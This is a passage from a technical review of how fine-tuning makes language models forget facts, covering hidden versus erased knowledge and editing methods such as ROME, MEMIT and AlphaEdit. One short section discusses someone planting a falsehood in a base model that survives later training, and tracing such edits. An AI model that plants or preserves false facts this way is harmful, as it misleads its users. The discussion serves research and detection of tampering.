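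That is close to the guessing explanation that Kaplan and colleagues rejected, but the two studies don't really conflict. Kaplan and colleagues mixed known and unknown facts about the same relations, so their model kept practising recall for each kind of question. This practice may have prevented the damage that Dang and colleagues found, leaving interference as the main cause.

Dang and colleagues also measured how strongly the model attends to a person's name just before answering. They averaged this over layers 12 to 24 of 28, where attention to the name is strongest. Attention to the name and accuracy both fell as the share of unknown facts rose. A penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state reduced the damage.

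But the penalty experiment doesn't fully support the idea that weaker attention to names causes the errors. On the Wikidata questions, accuracy improved under the penalty even though attention to the names fell further. The penalty also restricts many other changes in the model, and restricting any of them could have improved accuracy. Earlier work on recall gives another reason for caution, because attention weights show where a head reads from but not what it passes on.

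The KnownPatch remedy saves some known facts for the end of training. In the hardest test, the model trained first on unknown facts of every type, then on known facts, which made up the last 20% of the data. Compared with a model trained entirely on known facts, it was almost as accurate on the test people and slightly more accurate on the Wikidata questions. Shuffling the same data together worked less well, so the order matters. Even 5% of known facts at the end helped. The remedy also worked for attributes that the final batch didn't cover.

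The final batch contained none of the test facts, so it couldn't have retaught them. They must have survived in the weights while the model failed to recall them. The main experiments don't show how the final stage affects the newly learned facts, and any loss of those facts would matter most to anyone training a specialist model.

Damage also appeared in continued pretraining, though it was mild until the researchers increased the number of weight updates by cutting the batch size from 16 to 1. The model then gave the correct birth year 1.9% of the time after training on unknown people, compared with 41.9% after training on known ones. The training text was a string of questions and answers, so the experiment was closer to fine-tuning than to training on medical papers.

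The wording of a question also affected how far the damage spread. After training on unknown facts for a reasoning task, such as judging whether someone's birth year is odd, accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with nearly the same words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. Test questions that resemble the training format may therefore exaggerate how much a specialist model has lost.

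### Music heard and music described

Most of these experiments use text alone. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that take both sound and text forget differently depending on whether they received the information as sound or as text. For example, such a model can answer a question about the mood or instruments of a piece of music by listening to a clip or reading a description.

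They trained four such models on both versions of the same questions, then trained them further with wrong answers, which were the same for both versions. They then tested the models on 500 other questions and scored each answer by how close its meaning was to that of the correct one. Qwen2-Audio's score fell by 0.235 with spoken questions and by 0.289 with written ones. The drop was larger with written questions in all four models, by between 0.029 and 0.106.

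The gap also appeared when the wrong answers came only with audio, and when the later training was an unrelated task with correct labels. Mixing 10% of the earlier material into the later training reduced forgetting in both cases but left the gap at 0.051. Freezing either the early or the later layers didn't remove it.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, models became worse at getting from a recording or a description of music to the right label, and the decline was larger for descriptions. This is a useful result about access to knowledge. The researchers conclude that knowledge acquired by reading is easier to forget than knowledge acquired by listening, but the experiment doesn't quite test whether a stored fact lasts longer if the model first heard it. The models already understood a good deal about music, and the researchers kept the test pieces out of training. Every test question also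 came with the clip or its description, so the model could work out the answer from that.

### Protecting old facts by choosing which weights change

Some training methods try to find the weights that old knowledge depends on and protect them. L2-LoRA, for example, discourages changes in the lower layers. Soft-masking is an earlier example. *Adapting a Language Model While Preserving its General Knowledge* (Ke, Shao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to RoBERTa, a small language model that fills in missing words.

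They first estimated how important each attention head is to the general model. They ran the same text through the model twice with different random units switched off, and measured how much each head affected the difference between the two results. During domain training, they then reduced the updates to each head:

update used = (1 − I) × normal update,

where I is the head's importance on a scale from 0 to 1. The model still used every head at full strength to make predictions. A further term in the loss encouraged the adapted model's representations to differ from those of its most general heads.

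The average score on classification tasks in six fields was 73.6 without domain training, 76.4 with ordinary domain training and 78.7 with the full method. With random importance values, the full method scored 76.4, so the importance estimates helped. But the estimates are also used in the extra loss term, which makes it hard to attribute the gain to protecting particular heads. Soft-masking alone averaged 77.1, and in all three academic fields it scored lower than random values with the extra term.

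Oddly, the published formula protects unusually unimportant heads as strongly as unusually important ones, because it uses the absolute difference between a head's importance and the average. All the tests came from the new fields, so they show that the method helped adaptation but don't show whether it preserved old facts.

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2025) designed *LoKI* around MLP blocks, on the theory that these blocks store facts. The method groups the weights in each block's second matrix into units, each producing one number in the block's output, and trains only the units it selects.

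1. Run the base model on 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. For each unit, estimate its contribution to the answer by scaling its output from zero to its normal value in seven steps and averaging the slope of the answer's score.
2. For each question, list the units with the lowest contributions in each layer.
3. Select the units that appear on these lists most often, taking the same number from every layer.
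4. Train only the selected units and freeze the rest of the model.

Wang and colleagues used LoKI to train Llama 3.1 8B to call software functions, and compared the resulting model with an existing one trained on the same data with LoRA. With 30% of the units trainable, the LoKI model scored 58.9% on the new task, and the LoRA model scored 58.3%. Across six general tests, scores fell from the base model's by an average of 1.2% for the LoKI model and 16.1% for the LoRA model.

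Little of that difference comes from questions about facts. On TriviaQA, the test of factual knowledge, the base model scored 65.8%, LoKI 65.5% and the LoRA model 64.6%. The LoRA model's scores fell most on two tests of common sense. On one, WinoGrande, it scored 42.8%, below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests it often failed to answer in the expected form.

LoKI's units don't correspond to individual facts either. In the key-value account of MLP blocks, each unit controls one entry of every stored value. Training one unit therefore changes a small part of every memory in the layer, and freezing it doesn't fully protect any fact.

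Wang and colleagues tested their importance scores by setting the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring 1% of units to zero. Removing the highest-scoring units did much more harm overall, especially to mathematics. But accuracy on TriviaQA fell to 62.3% without the highest-scoring units and 62.1% without the lowest-scoring ones, so the scores didn't identify where the facts were.

They also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to rank search results, using 10% of the units each time.

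| Units trained | TriviaQA | Average fall on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.4% | – |
| Lowest scores, equal number per layer | 20.5% | 8.9% |
| Lowest scores, any layer | 9.8% | 30.5% |
| Highest scores, any layer | 11.0% | 39.0% |

Spreading the changes evenly over the layers made a large difference. Without it, training the supposedly unimportant units damaged factual recall slightly more than training the important ones. The main experiments don't include a random choice of units with an equal number per layer, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the even spread alone.

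Neither method's success is good evidence that the protected weights store old facts. The explanation that gentler updates do less harm is closer to the truth, but also too simple. Training fewer weights can't be the reason, because LoKI changed 563 million weights in Llama and the LoRA model changed only 42 million. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on the size of weight changes saved only about 3 points of old knowledge.

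The number of new facts a model learns seems to matter more than which part of it is trained. When Kaplan and colleagues trained different parts of the network, accuracy on old facts generally fell in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Training only the second MLP matrix, which LoKI partly trains, taught the model 8.6% of the new facts and left accuracy on the old ones at 91.8%. Training the whole MLP taught it 94.1% of the new facts and left accuracy on the old ones at 78.2%. LoKI may therefore preserve old facts partly because it adds few new ones. That is no drawback when the task is calling functions or ranking search results, but a medical model would have to learn many new facts, and nobody has shown that LoKI can teach them without the usual loss of old ones.

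## A mathematical model of forgetting: facts hidden and facts erased

When a model gets a question wrong that it answered correctly before specialised training, the training may have erased the fact by overwriting the stored information. Or it may only have hidden the fact, so that the information is still stored but the model no longer outputs it.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, a1, a2, b1 and b2, and the model gives them scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The correct answer, a1, then has a probability of 81%. Training on new facts adds 5 to both b scores, which lowers the probability of a1 to 6%. The fact is hidden rather than erased, because a1 still scores two points more than a2, and subtracting 5 from the b scores restores its original probability. Now suppose training has also changed the scores of a1 and a2 to 1.5 and 2. Subtracting 5 from the b scores leaves 1.5, 2, 0 and 0,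 so the model answers a2, because training has erased the information that favoured a1 over a2.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, called a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when it doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the model still held the old facts, they trained copies of it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half, which covered different facts. Copies saved during the first 150 steps got nearly everything right, and copies from the end of training still got 96%.

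Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of task alignment, the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task. This does little to explain how the drop happens, especially as the old and new questions had the same format. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reported a similar collapse and described the old knowledge as erased. Attention patterns stayed stable during that collapse, and a small feed-forward network without attention reproduced it, which suggested that a simple model of memory might be enough to explain it.

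### A collapse that partly reverses

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of forgetting to explain an odd pattern in a small transformer. They had trained the transformer on six facts, such as birthplace and employer, about each of 4,000 invented people. For each attribute, they split the possible answers at random into two halves. They gave the 2,000 people in group A answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B answers from the second. They then continued training on 500 new people only.

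When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When they came only from the second half, recall of B hardly changed at first, but recall of A fell sharply. Recall of A then partly recovered, although no fact about A appeared in the training data, and later declined slowly. In a version with MLP blocks, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, rose back to 93% and then fell to 75%.

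In the version without MLP blocks, recall of A fell as low as 12%. Even then, the correct answer ranked first among the answers in its own half for 86% of the facts. Most of A was therefore in the same position as a1 after the b scores rose.

### The memory model

The memory model stores each fact as a link between a key, which stands for the question, and an answer. The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ.

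Here μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to that fact, and α sets how much of the key is shared. In a question about someone's birthplace, the wording would supply the shared part and the person's name would supply the individual part.

A first matrix turns the key into a hidden vector, hᵢ = W₁kᵢ. Normalisation then rescales this vector to a fixed length, √d, where d is its number of entries. Transformers do this before each block and again before the output. A second matrix, the readout, turns the result into a score for each answer:

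scores = W₂ (√d hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖).

Palit and colleagues used 128 entries, 32 answers split into two halves, and 128 facts in each of the three groups. Like the transformer, the model first learned A and B, then trained only on new facts with answers from B's half.

### Why the old facts move together

Let δ_b be the slope of the loss on new fact b with respect to its hidden vector, so that moving the vector against δ_b improves the answer. With n new facts, training changes the first matrix at the rate

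dW₁/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b δ_b k_bᵀ.

An old fact's key never changes, but its hidden vector is W₁ times that key, so it moves too:

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b.

The overlap k_b · k_a also appeared in Kaplan and colleagues' account of interference between similar names. Here it is nearly the same for every pair of facts, because random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular and only the shared part, α, remains. Replacing each overlap with α gives

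dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error over the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact a is, so all the old vectors move in the same direction at the same speed. This is the common shift.

The average error is large at first because the model spreads its guesses over both halves of the answers, while the new answers all lie in the second half. Training on each new fact therefore pushes its guesses towards that half. The pushes towards particular answers within the half differ from fact to fact and largely cancel, leaving a common shift that raises the scores of B's answers as a group. This shift hides the facts in A but does little harm to those in B.

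The shift also happens much faster than the model learns individual facts. A new fact's own error affects its hidden vector with a weight of 1/n, while the average error affects every hidden vector with a weight of α. With n = 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the average error has 64 times the weight.

### Why normalisation enlarges the shift and then withdraws it

Because normalisation fixes a vector's total length, a larger shared shift makes the individual part smaller. If the individual part has length 1 and the shift has length 3, then after normalisation the individual part is only 1/√10, or about 32%, as long as the whole vector.

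Let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of the individual part, treated as equal for all new facts. Palit and colleagues derive

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_shared − sγ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

The two γ terms are margins averaged over the new facts. γ_shared measures how far the shared direction favours the correct answer over the model's current predictions, and γ_individual measures the same for the individual parts. The sign of σγ_shared − sγ_individual determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

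At the start, s is zero, and γ_shared is positive because moving the predictions towards the second half improves the new answers. As the shift grows, the predictions move to that half. Once they are there, the shared direction can't help choose among that half's answers, so γ_shared falls to about zero.

The shift nevertheless keeps growing, because γ_individual is still negative. The model has not yet learned the new facts, and their individual parts strongly favour wrong answers. A larger shift shrinks those parts, which lowers the loss.

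Eventually the individual parts point to the right answers, and γ_individual turns positive. The shift now drowns out useful information, so the same term changes sign and training removes the shift. This also removes it from the old facts, which use the same matrix, and their answers reappear.

Removing any of the three ingredients changes what happens to A.

| Change to the memory model | Effect on recall of A |
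|---|---|
| Keys share less | The collapse weakens until only slow forgetting remains |
| New answers come from both halves | Slow forgetting only |
| No normalisation | Collapse without recovery |

In the second case, the old vectors still move together almost as far, but their push towards the second half is only a tenth as strong. In the third case, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_shared, which has no term to counteract the shift.

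Palit and colleagues compared the more general form of their equation, which doesn't assume equal lengths, with the shift in a simulated run. It matched to within 1% of the shift's range. Because they supplied the equation with margins measured during that run, the match confirms the derivation but doesn't show that the equation could predict forgetting from the training data alone.

### Why some of the damage remains

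Recovery is incomplete partly because the force that removes the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear. The readout matrix also comes to favour the new answers, and nothing reverses that. When the researchers froze the readout, recall of A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

Each old vector also drifts in its own direction. The individual parts of two keys overlap slightly by chance, so every new fact shifts every old one by a small and different amount. No term in the equations reverses these shifts, so they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. When the model got a fact in A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

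The researchers separated the two kinds of damage by removing the part of the change in W₁ that acts on the shared direction. This raised recall of A from 17% to 100% at the lowest point, and from 55% to 91% after about 1,000 steps. So even after the recovery, most of the missing facts were still hidden, and drift accounted for about 9 of the 45 missing percentage points.

### Tests in trained transformers

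In the transformer, Palit and colleagues measured how the answer scores for each old fact had changed since the new training began. They averaged this change over all the facts in A about the same attribute, such as birthplace, and subtracted the average. This removed the collapse, and at the lowest point the version with MLP blocks rose from 53% to 99%.

The reverse test, which kept only the average change, was less clear-cut. Recall fell less than it had in training, particularly in the version with MLP blocks. The shared shift brings old facts close to the point where recall fails, and individual drift then pushes many of them past it. Drift therefore contributes to the collapse as well as to the later erosion.

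The timing fits the theory. In the version without MLP blocks, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With only 125 new people, the collapse was shallower and did not end until the model recalled 89% of the new facts.

The shift came mainly from weights that write content into the residual stream. In the version with MLP blocks, restoring the MLP weights removed 46% of the shift, and restoring attention's value and output matrices removed 47%. The matrices that determine where heads attend accounted for 3%. Dang and colleagues had linked forgetting to weaker attention to names, but in this experiment heads could attend to the right place and still retrieve the wrong content.

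The old and new people in Zheng and colleagues' study seem to have come from a single population, with the same range of answers. Under Palit and colleagues' account, forgetting should then be slow, but Zheng and colleagues saw a collapse. The common shift may therefore be only one of several ways to hide facts.

### A pretrained language model

The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a general model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 old facts, 87% of which the model recalled correctly before the new training. In one run, they taught it about 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages. In another, they taught it the manufacturers of real but obscure products. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to any of the old facts.

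Because a pretrained model has no single shared direction to look up, the researchers took the change in each weight matrix and removed its top singular direction, the single pattern that accounts for the largest share of the change. This direction typically held about 15% of the change's squared size.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
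|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing, which is good evidence that many of the missing facts were hidden. The edit also removed much of what the model had just learned, so it isn't a practical remedy. But it did more than undo some of the training. When the edited model knew 34% of the product facts, it recalled 88% of the old ones, compared with 73% for the unedited model at the same stage.

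Without the edit, old facts partly recovered after training on invented people but kept declining after training on products. Palit and colleagues explain this difference by noting that a product's type is a clue to its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker. On their account, the shared direction therefore continues to help with the new answers, γ_shared stays positive, and training does not reverse the shift. This is plausible, but the two sets of facts differ in other ways. Assigning the same manufacturers to the same products at random would be a cleaner test.

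### Fast and slow forgetting

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar separation without teaching the models any new facts. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then continued training them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half, but for far longer they could still interpret those rules in a prompt and use them to predict what came next.

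The time until the models stopped producing the rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time until they lost the internal representations was proportional to 1/η². This would be expected if steady movement in one direction causes the first loss and accumulated random movement causes the second. After t steps, steady movement covers a distance of ηt, but random movement covers only about η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a third would therefore make the first loss take three times as long and the second nine times as long.

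This supports the distinction between hidden and erased facts, though the slow process may differ between the two papers. Luo and colleagues attribute it to noise in the updates, whereas the drift that Palit and colleagues describe comes from the particular new facts the model learns. The outputs in Luo and colleagues' main experiments also didn't recover by themselves.

### Lost capacity and disrupted readout

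*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting in terms of features, which are concepts or patterns that a network represents as directions in its activations. Each feature i has a vector φᵢ, and later layers read the feature by measuring how far an activation extends along a particular direction. Training can rotate φᵢ or change its length.

Either change can disrupt the readout while leaving the information intact. If a feature has rotated and the later layers still read the old direction, adjusting those layers can recover it. But a feature can also lose capacity, which Masip and colleagues define as

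Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²,

with the sum taken over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. If two features have length 1 and overlap by 0.6, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36) = 0.74. If one then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41, because the other now contributes more of what a readout picks up. Later layers can't recover capacity lost in this way.

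The common shift looks mostly like a readout problem, since it moves the old facts as a group and preserves the differences between them. Normalisation also shrinks the part specific to each fact, which resembles a fading feature, but in Palit and colleagues' model those parts grow back when the shift goes away.

An experiment by Masip and colleagues suggests that forgetting in practice can be mostly a loss of capacity. They trained an image model on five pairs of object classes, one pair after another, and tracked each task's most important features with crosscoders, a tool for matching features between models. Rebuilding the original readout restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others, while the features had weakened. The features were approximations, so the rebuilt readout may have missed information that was still there. The experiment was also small and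 used an image model, and facts in a language model may behave differently.

### When a specialist corpus would fit the model

Any transformer used for domain adaptation meets the normalisation condition. Shared keys are likely when the training material has a repetitive form, such as thousands of exam questions, and less likely when it is a varied collection of papers.

The answers in a specialist corpus are often concentrated too. A medical model, for example, learns mostly to produce drugs, diseases and doses. The common shift would then hide old non-medical facts. Old medical facts would be like group B, whose answers the shift favours. In the memory model, B escaped most of the collapse but eroded steadily afterwards, and removing the shift hardly helped. A general knowledge test might therefore exaggerate how much a medical model has permanently lost, while the facts most at risk of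 erasure would be medical ones.

Hidden facts probably wouldn't return by themselves. Medical facts are more like the real products than the invented people, because a drug's name often indicates its class, so the shared direction would stay useful.

Mixing general text into the corpus should weaken the shift. In the memory model, including 16 of A's 128 facts in the new training raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. So rehearsing some old facts protects the others more from being hidden than from being erased. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in real models, but this result doesn't show which kind of forgetting the mixing prevents.

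A fall and recovery on real text may have a different cause. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained OpenLlama-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text. Its scores on medical tests fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then rose above their starting point. Its scores on general tests also fell and recovered. A shift towards medical answers would not obviously lower medical scores, and Guo and colleagues suggest instead that the model temporarily became worse at following instructions.

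Training may also damage the readout itself. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, continued pretraining several models on Korean text and measured how much their loss rose on English and code. In five of the six models, freezing the least active part of the readout, mostly the weights for tokens that were rare in the new text, prevented 31–51% of that rise. Every training step slightly lowers the scores of absent tokens, and Adam, a widely used training algorithm, turns these small but consistent changes into full-sized steps. Palit and colleagues trained their memory model with plain gradient descent, so their results may understate this effect.

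Han and colleagues also offer a check that a developer can run before training. They measure the share of the old text made up of tokens that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. For Pythia-410M, the share was 34% with a maths corpus, 56% with code and 63% with Korean, and loss rose in the same order, by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66. An English medical corpus would probably be closer to maths than to Korean. The share can be used to rank corpora for one model, but it doesn't predict how many facts that model will lose.

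A developer could check whether a specialist model has hidden or erased an old fact by comparing its answer to an open question with how it ranks similar answers. If the model no longer names the capital of Peru but still scores Lima above every other city, the fact is probably hidden. A multiple-choice test can therefore fail to detect that a fact is hidden when it scores only options of the same kind, because a shift that lowers all their scores equally leaves the right answer ranked first.

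## Tests of editing: can adapted facts be corrected, and do corrections last?

A developer who finds a wrong fact in a specialist model can train it further on documents that state the right one. Knowledge editing, which takes less compute, directly changes a few weights or activations, aiming to alter one fact and leave the others alone. The main studies of editing all use general models, including one that edits medical facts into ordinary chat models, so direct evidence about correcting a specialist model is still missing.

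### Changing the value behind a key

ROME (rank-one model editing) is the method that Meng and colleagues used to move the Space Needle to Paris. It treats the second matrix of one MLP block, W, as a memory. The key k is the vector that reaches W at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the output Wk. (Here the key is the whole pattern of unit activations, not the weights of a single unit.)

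1. To find the key, run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and average the vectors that reach W.
2. To find the new value v, search for an output of the block that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it maps k to v.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which directions are common among keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse makes the update smaller along those directions.

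The edit still changes the values of other subjects if their keys overlap with k. If C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, an overlap of 0.3 shifts the other subject's value by 30% of the edit. In their account of forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues give the same reason for the damage that ordinary training does to similar names.

### Thousands of edits

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the differences between the desired and current values in a matrix R. The update to one layer is

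Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where C₀ stands for the keys already in the memory. A larger C₀ protects old facts more but fits the new ones less exactly.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, these are layers 3 to 8. The method first finds the vector that layer 8 should produce at the subject's name. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. In a test with 10,000 facts from zsRE, a set of simple questions and answers, GPT-J got 26.4% of the answers right before editing and 96.7% after MEMIT, but only 21.0% after 10,000 ROME edits in a row.

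AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced, tries to stop edits from affecting other facts at all. It collects the keys of about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looks for directions that those keys don't use, called their null space. A projection matrix P removes everything else from the update. For every protected key k₀, then,

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀.

Suppose keys have three entries and the protected keys are nonzero only in the first two. An update can still give a new value to a new subject with the key (0.6, 0, 0.8) by acting on the third entry alone. If that entry were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the update would have to be eight times as large to have the same effect.

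Real keys use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused if its measured use is below a small threshold. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts that resemble the sample. In a test of 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% and MEMIT on 65.7%. The edits came from CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true facts with false ones. But the score for leaving related facts intact fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

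Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, nearly reproduced the original success rates on the same models. On newer models, AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven, and its performance declined after about 5,000 edits. Large numbers of edits also damaged the models' general ability and made their refusals less appropriate. AlphaEdit calculates its unused directions only once, from a fixed sample, so it's not surprising that the protection eventually fails.

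### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited general models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks. They used GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They made 100 to 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, which uses a small separate network to calculate the weight change. They then fine-tuned all the weights or used LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. They tested 254 combinations in total.

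On zsRE, an edit counted as successful if the new answer was the model's most likely output. On CounterFact, the new answer only had to be more likely than the old one. The table shows success on zsRE with 1,000 edits, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

| Model and editor | Before | LoRA | DoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
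| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

Cheng and colleagues describe the drop from 93.23% to 50.45%, for AlphaEdit on Llama 2 with LoRA, as the largest, but their results include larger ones, such as the drop to 24.4% when they trained all of the same model's weights. For GPT-2 XL, the 24.7% in the last column is about what the model scores on zsRE with no edits, so its answers showed almost none of the corrections.

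The exception is MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, where success rose by 3.37 points after full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that some edits in a batch had been blocking others. For example, one edit might lower the probability of "English" while another is meant to raise it, so the second could work once fine-tuning erased the first. Practice at answering questions may also have helped, since the zsRE answers are true and the model may have partly learned them already.

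Full fine-tuning did the most damage on average, but its effect varied between models. It hardly affected edits in GPT-J and removed most of them in Llama 2. The type of training data also mattered. After DoRA training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, 75.6% of 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J still worked, compared with 89.9% after training on commonsense questions. The difference was in the same direction in five of the six published comparisons. Domain adaptation also teaches many facts, so it may damage edits in a similar way, although this study did not include training on medical or legal text.

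### Why AlphaEdit's corrections are fragile

With 100 edits on Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's success by 9.7 points and AlphaEdit's by 35.4. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to AlphaEdit placing its edits in the null space, the directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. They argue that changes there don't affect the fine-tuning loss, so training can overwrite the edits.

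This explains why training wouldn't protect the edits, but not why it would change them. Under plain gradient descent, a weight matrix changes only along the directions of the keys it receives, so directions that the training examples never use stay the same. LoRA can still change these directions because its starting matrix is random, and Adam can because it enlarges very small gradients.

Fine-tuning can also change the key before it reaches the edited matrix. In the example with three entries, an edit that relies on a third entry of 0.1 loses half its effect if that entry falls to 0.05. AlphaEdit would be especially vulnerable because its edits are designed not to use the parts of a key that other facts share.

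A further experiment shows that corrections can fail without any change to the edited weights. The researchers made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned only the layers they had not edited. Edit success on CounterFact fell from 100% to 60.3%. Fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it slightly further, to 57.8%. The corrections were therefore still stored in the edited layers in the first case, but changes to the other layers hid them.

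Cheng and colleagues also report that training either group of layers removes more edits than training every layer, which left edit success at 90.6%. That comparison looks unreliable, because the figures they give for training every layer, with 100 and with 1,000 edits, are identical to those in their main results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. Their main results for Llama 2 are 61.0% and 56.9%, and with those figures, training only some layers would no longer appear to remove more edits.

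The measure of how many individual edits failed also has a problem. After 10,000 AlphaEdit changes to GPT-J, LoRA lowered the success rate by 39.8 percentage points, but the researchers report that only 25.3% of successful edits later failed. If both figures counted success the same way, the second would be at least 44%. The results therefore show a clear overall decline but don't establish the exact share of corrections lost.

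### Lost corrections and surviving tampering

If a hospital corrects a drug dose in a base model and then adapts the model to its own records, the adaptation may undo the correction. It is safer to adapt first and correct afterwards, or at least to retest every correction after adaptation. Testing a few examples isn't enough, because some edits last better than others. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues examined by hand, edits with common answers, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last. Those with rare answers, such as the biological order "Lecanorales", tended to fail, and specialist answers are often rare words.

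The opposite problem arises when someone has planted a falsehood in a base model and further training doesn't remove it. In the GPT-J experiment, 98.7% of MEMIT's edits still worked after full fine-tuning. Even when an edit disappears, the original fact may not come back. One edit changed a person's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

It may be better to look for tampering directly. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME update can help identify the edited layer. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and many facts, so it doesn't leave such a simple trace.

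### Correcting medical facts

Most tests of editing use short questions with one obvious subject. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, built a harder test from two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedExQA. They edited Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B, all general chat models, and measured three things:

- Efficacy is accuracy on exam questions that the model got wrong before the edit.
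- Generalisation is accuracy on new clinical scenarios that depend on the same medical fact, which the model also got wrong before.
- Retention is accuracy on other questions that the model got right before.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the new scenarios and the retention questions from the explanations that came with the exams. The researchers shuffled the answer options of the exam questions after editing, so the edited model couldn't answer correctly by memorising a letter. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA after single edits.

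| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

These figures are far below the 90% or more that such methods achieve on simple facts. This may be partly because a medical question often has no single subject whose key the editor can change. The exam questions from MedMCQA average 53 tokens and the new scenarios average 106, compared with 12 for zsRE.

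The results may be even weaker than they look. Guessing would score 25% on MedMCQA, which is about what MEMIT scored on generalisation. Efficacy and generalisation start at 0% only because the researchers selected questions that the model had failed. Selection also affects retention, because some of the model's correct answers before editing must have been lucky, and any disturbance could turn those into errors. Retesting the unedited model with slightly different prompts would show how much of each change comes from the edit.

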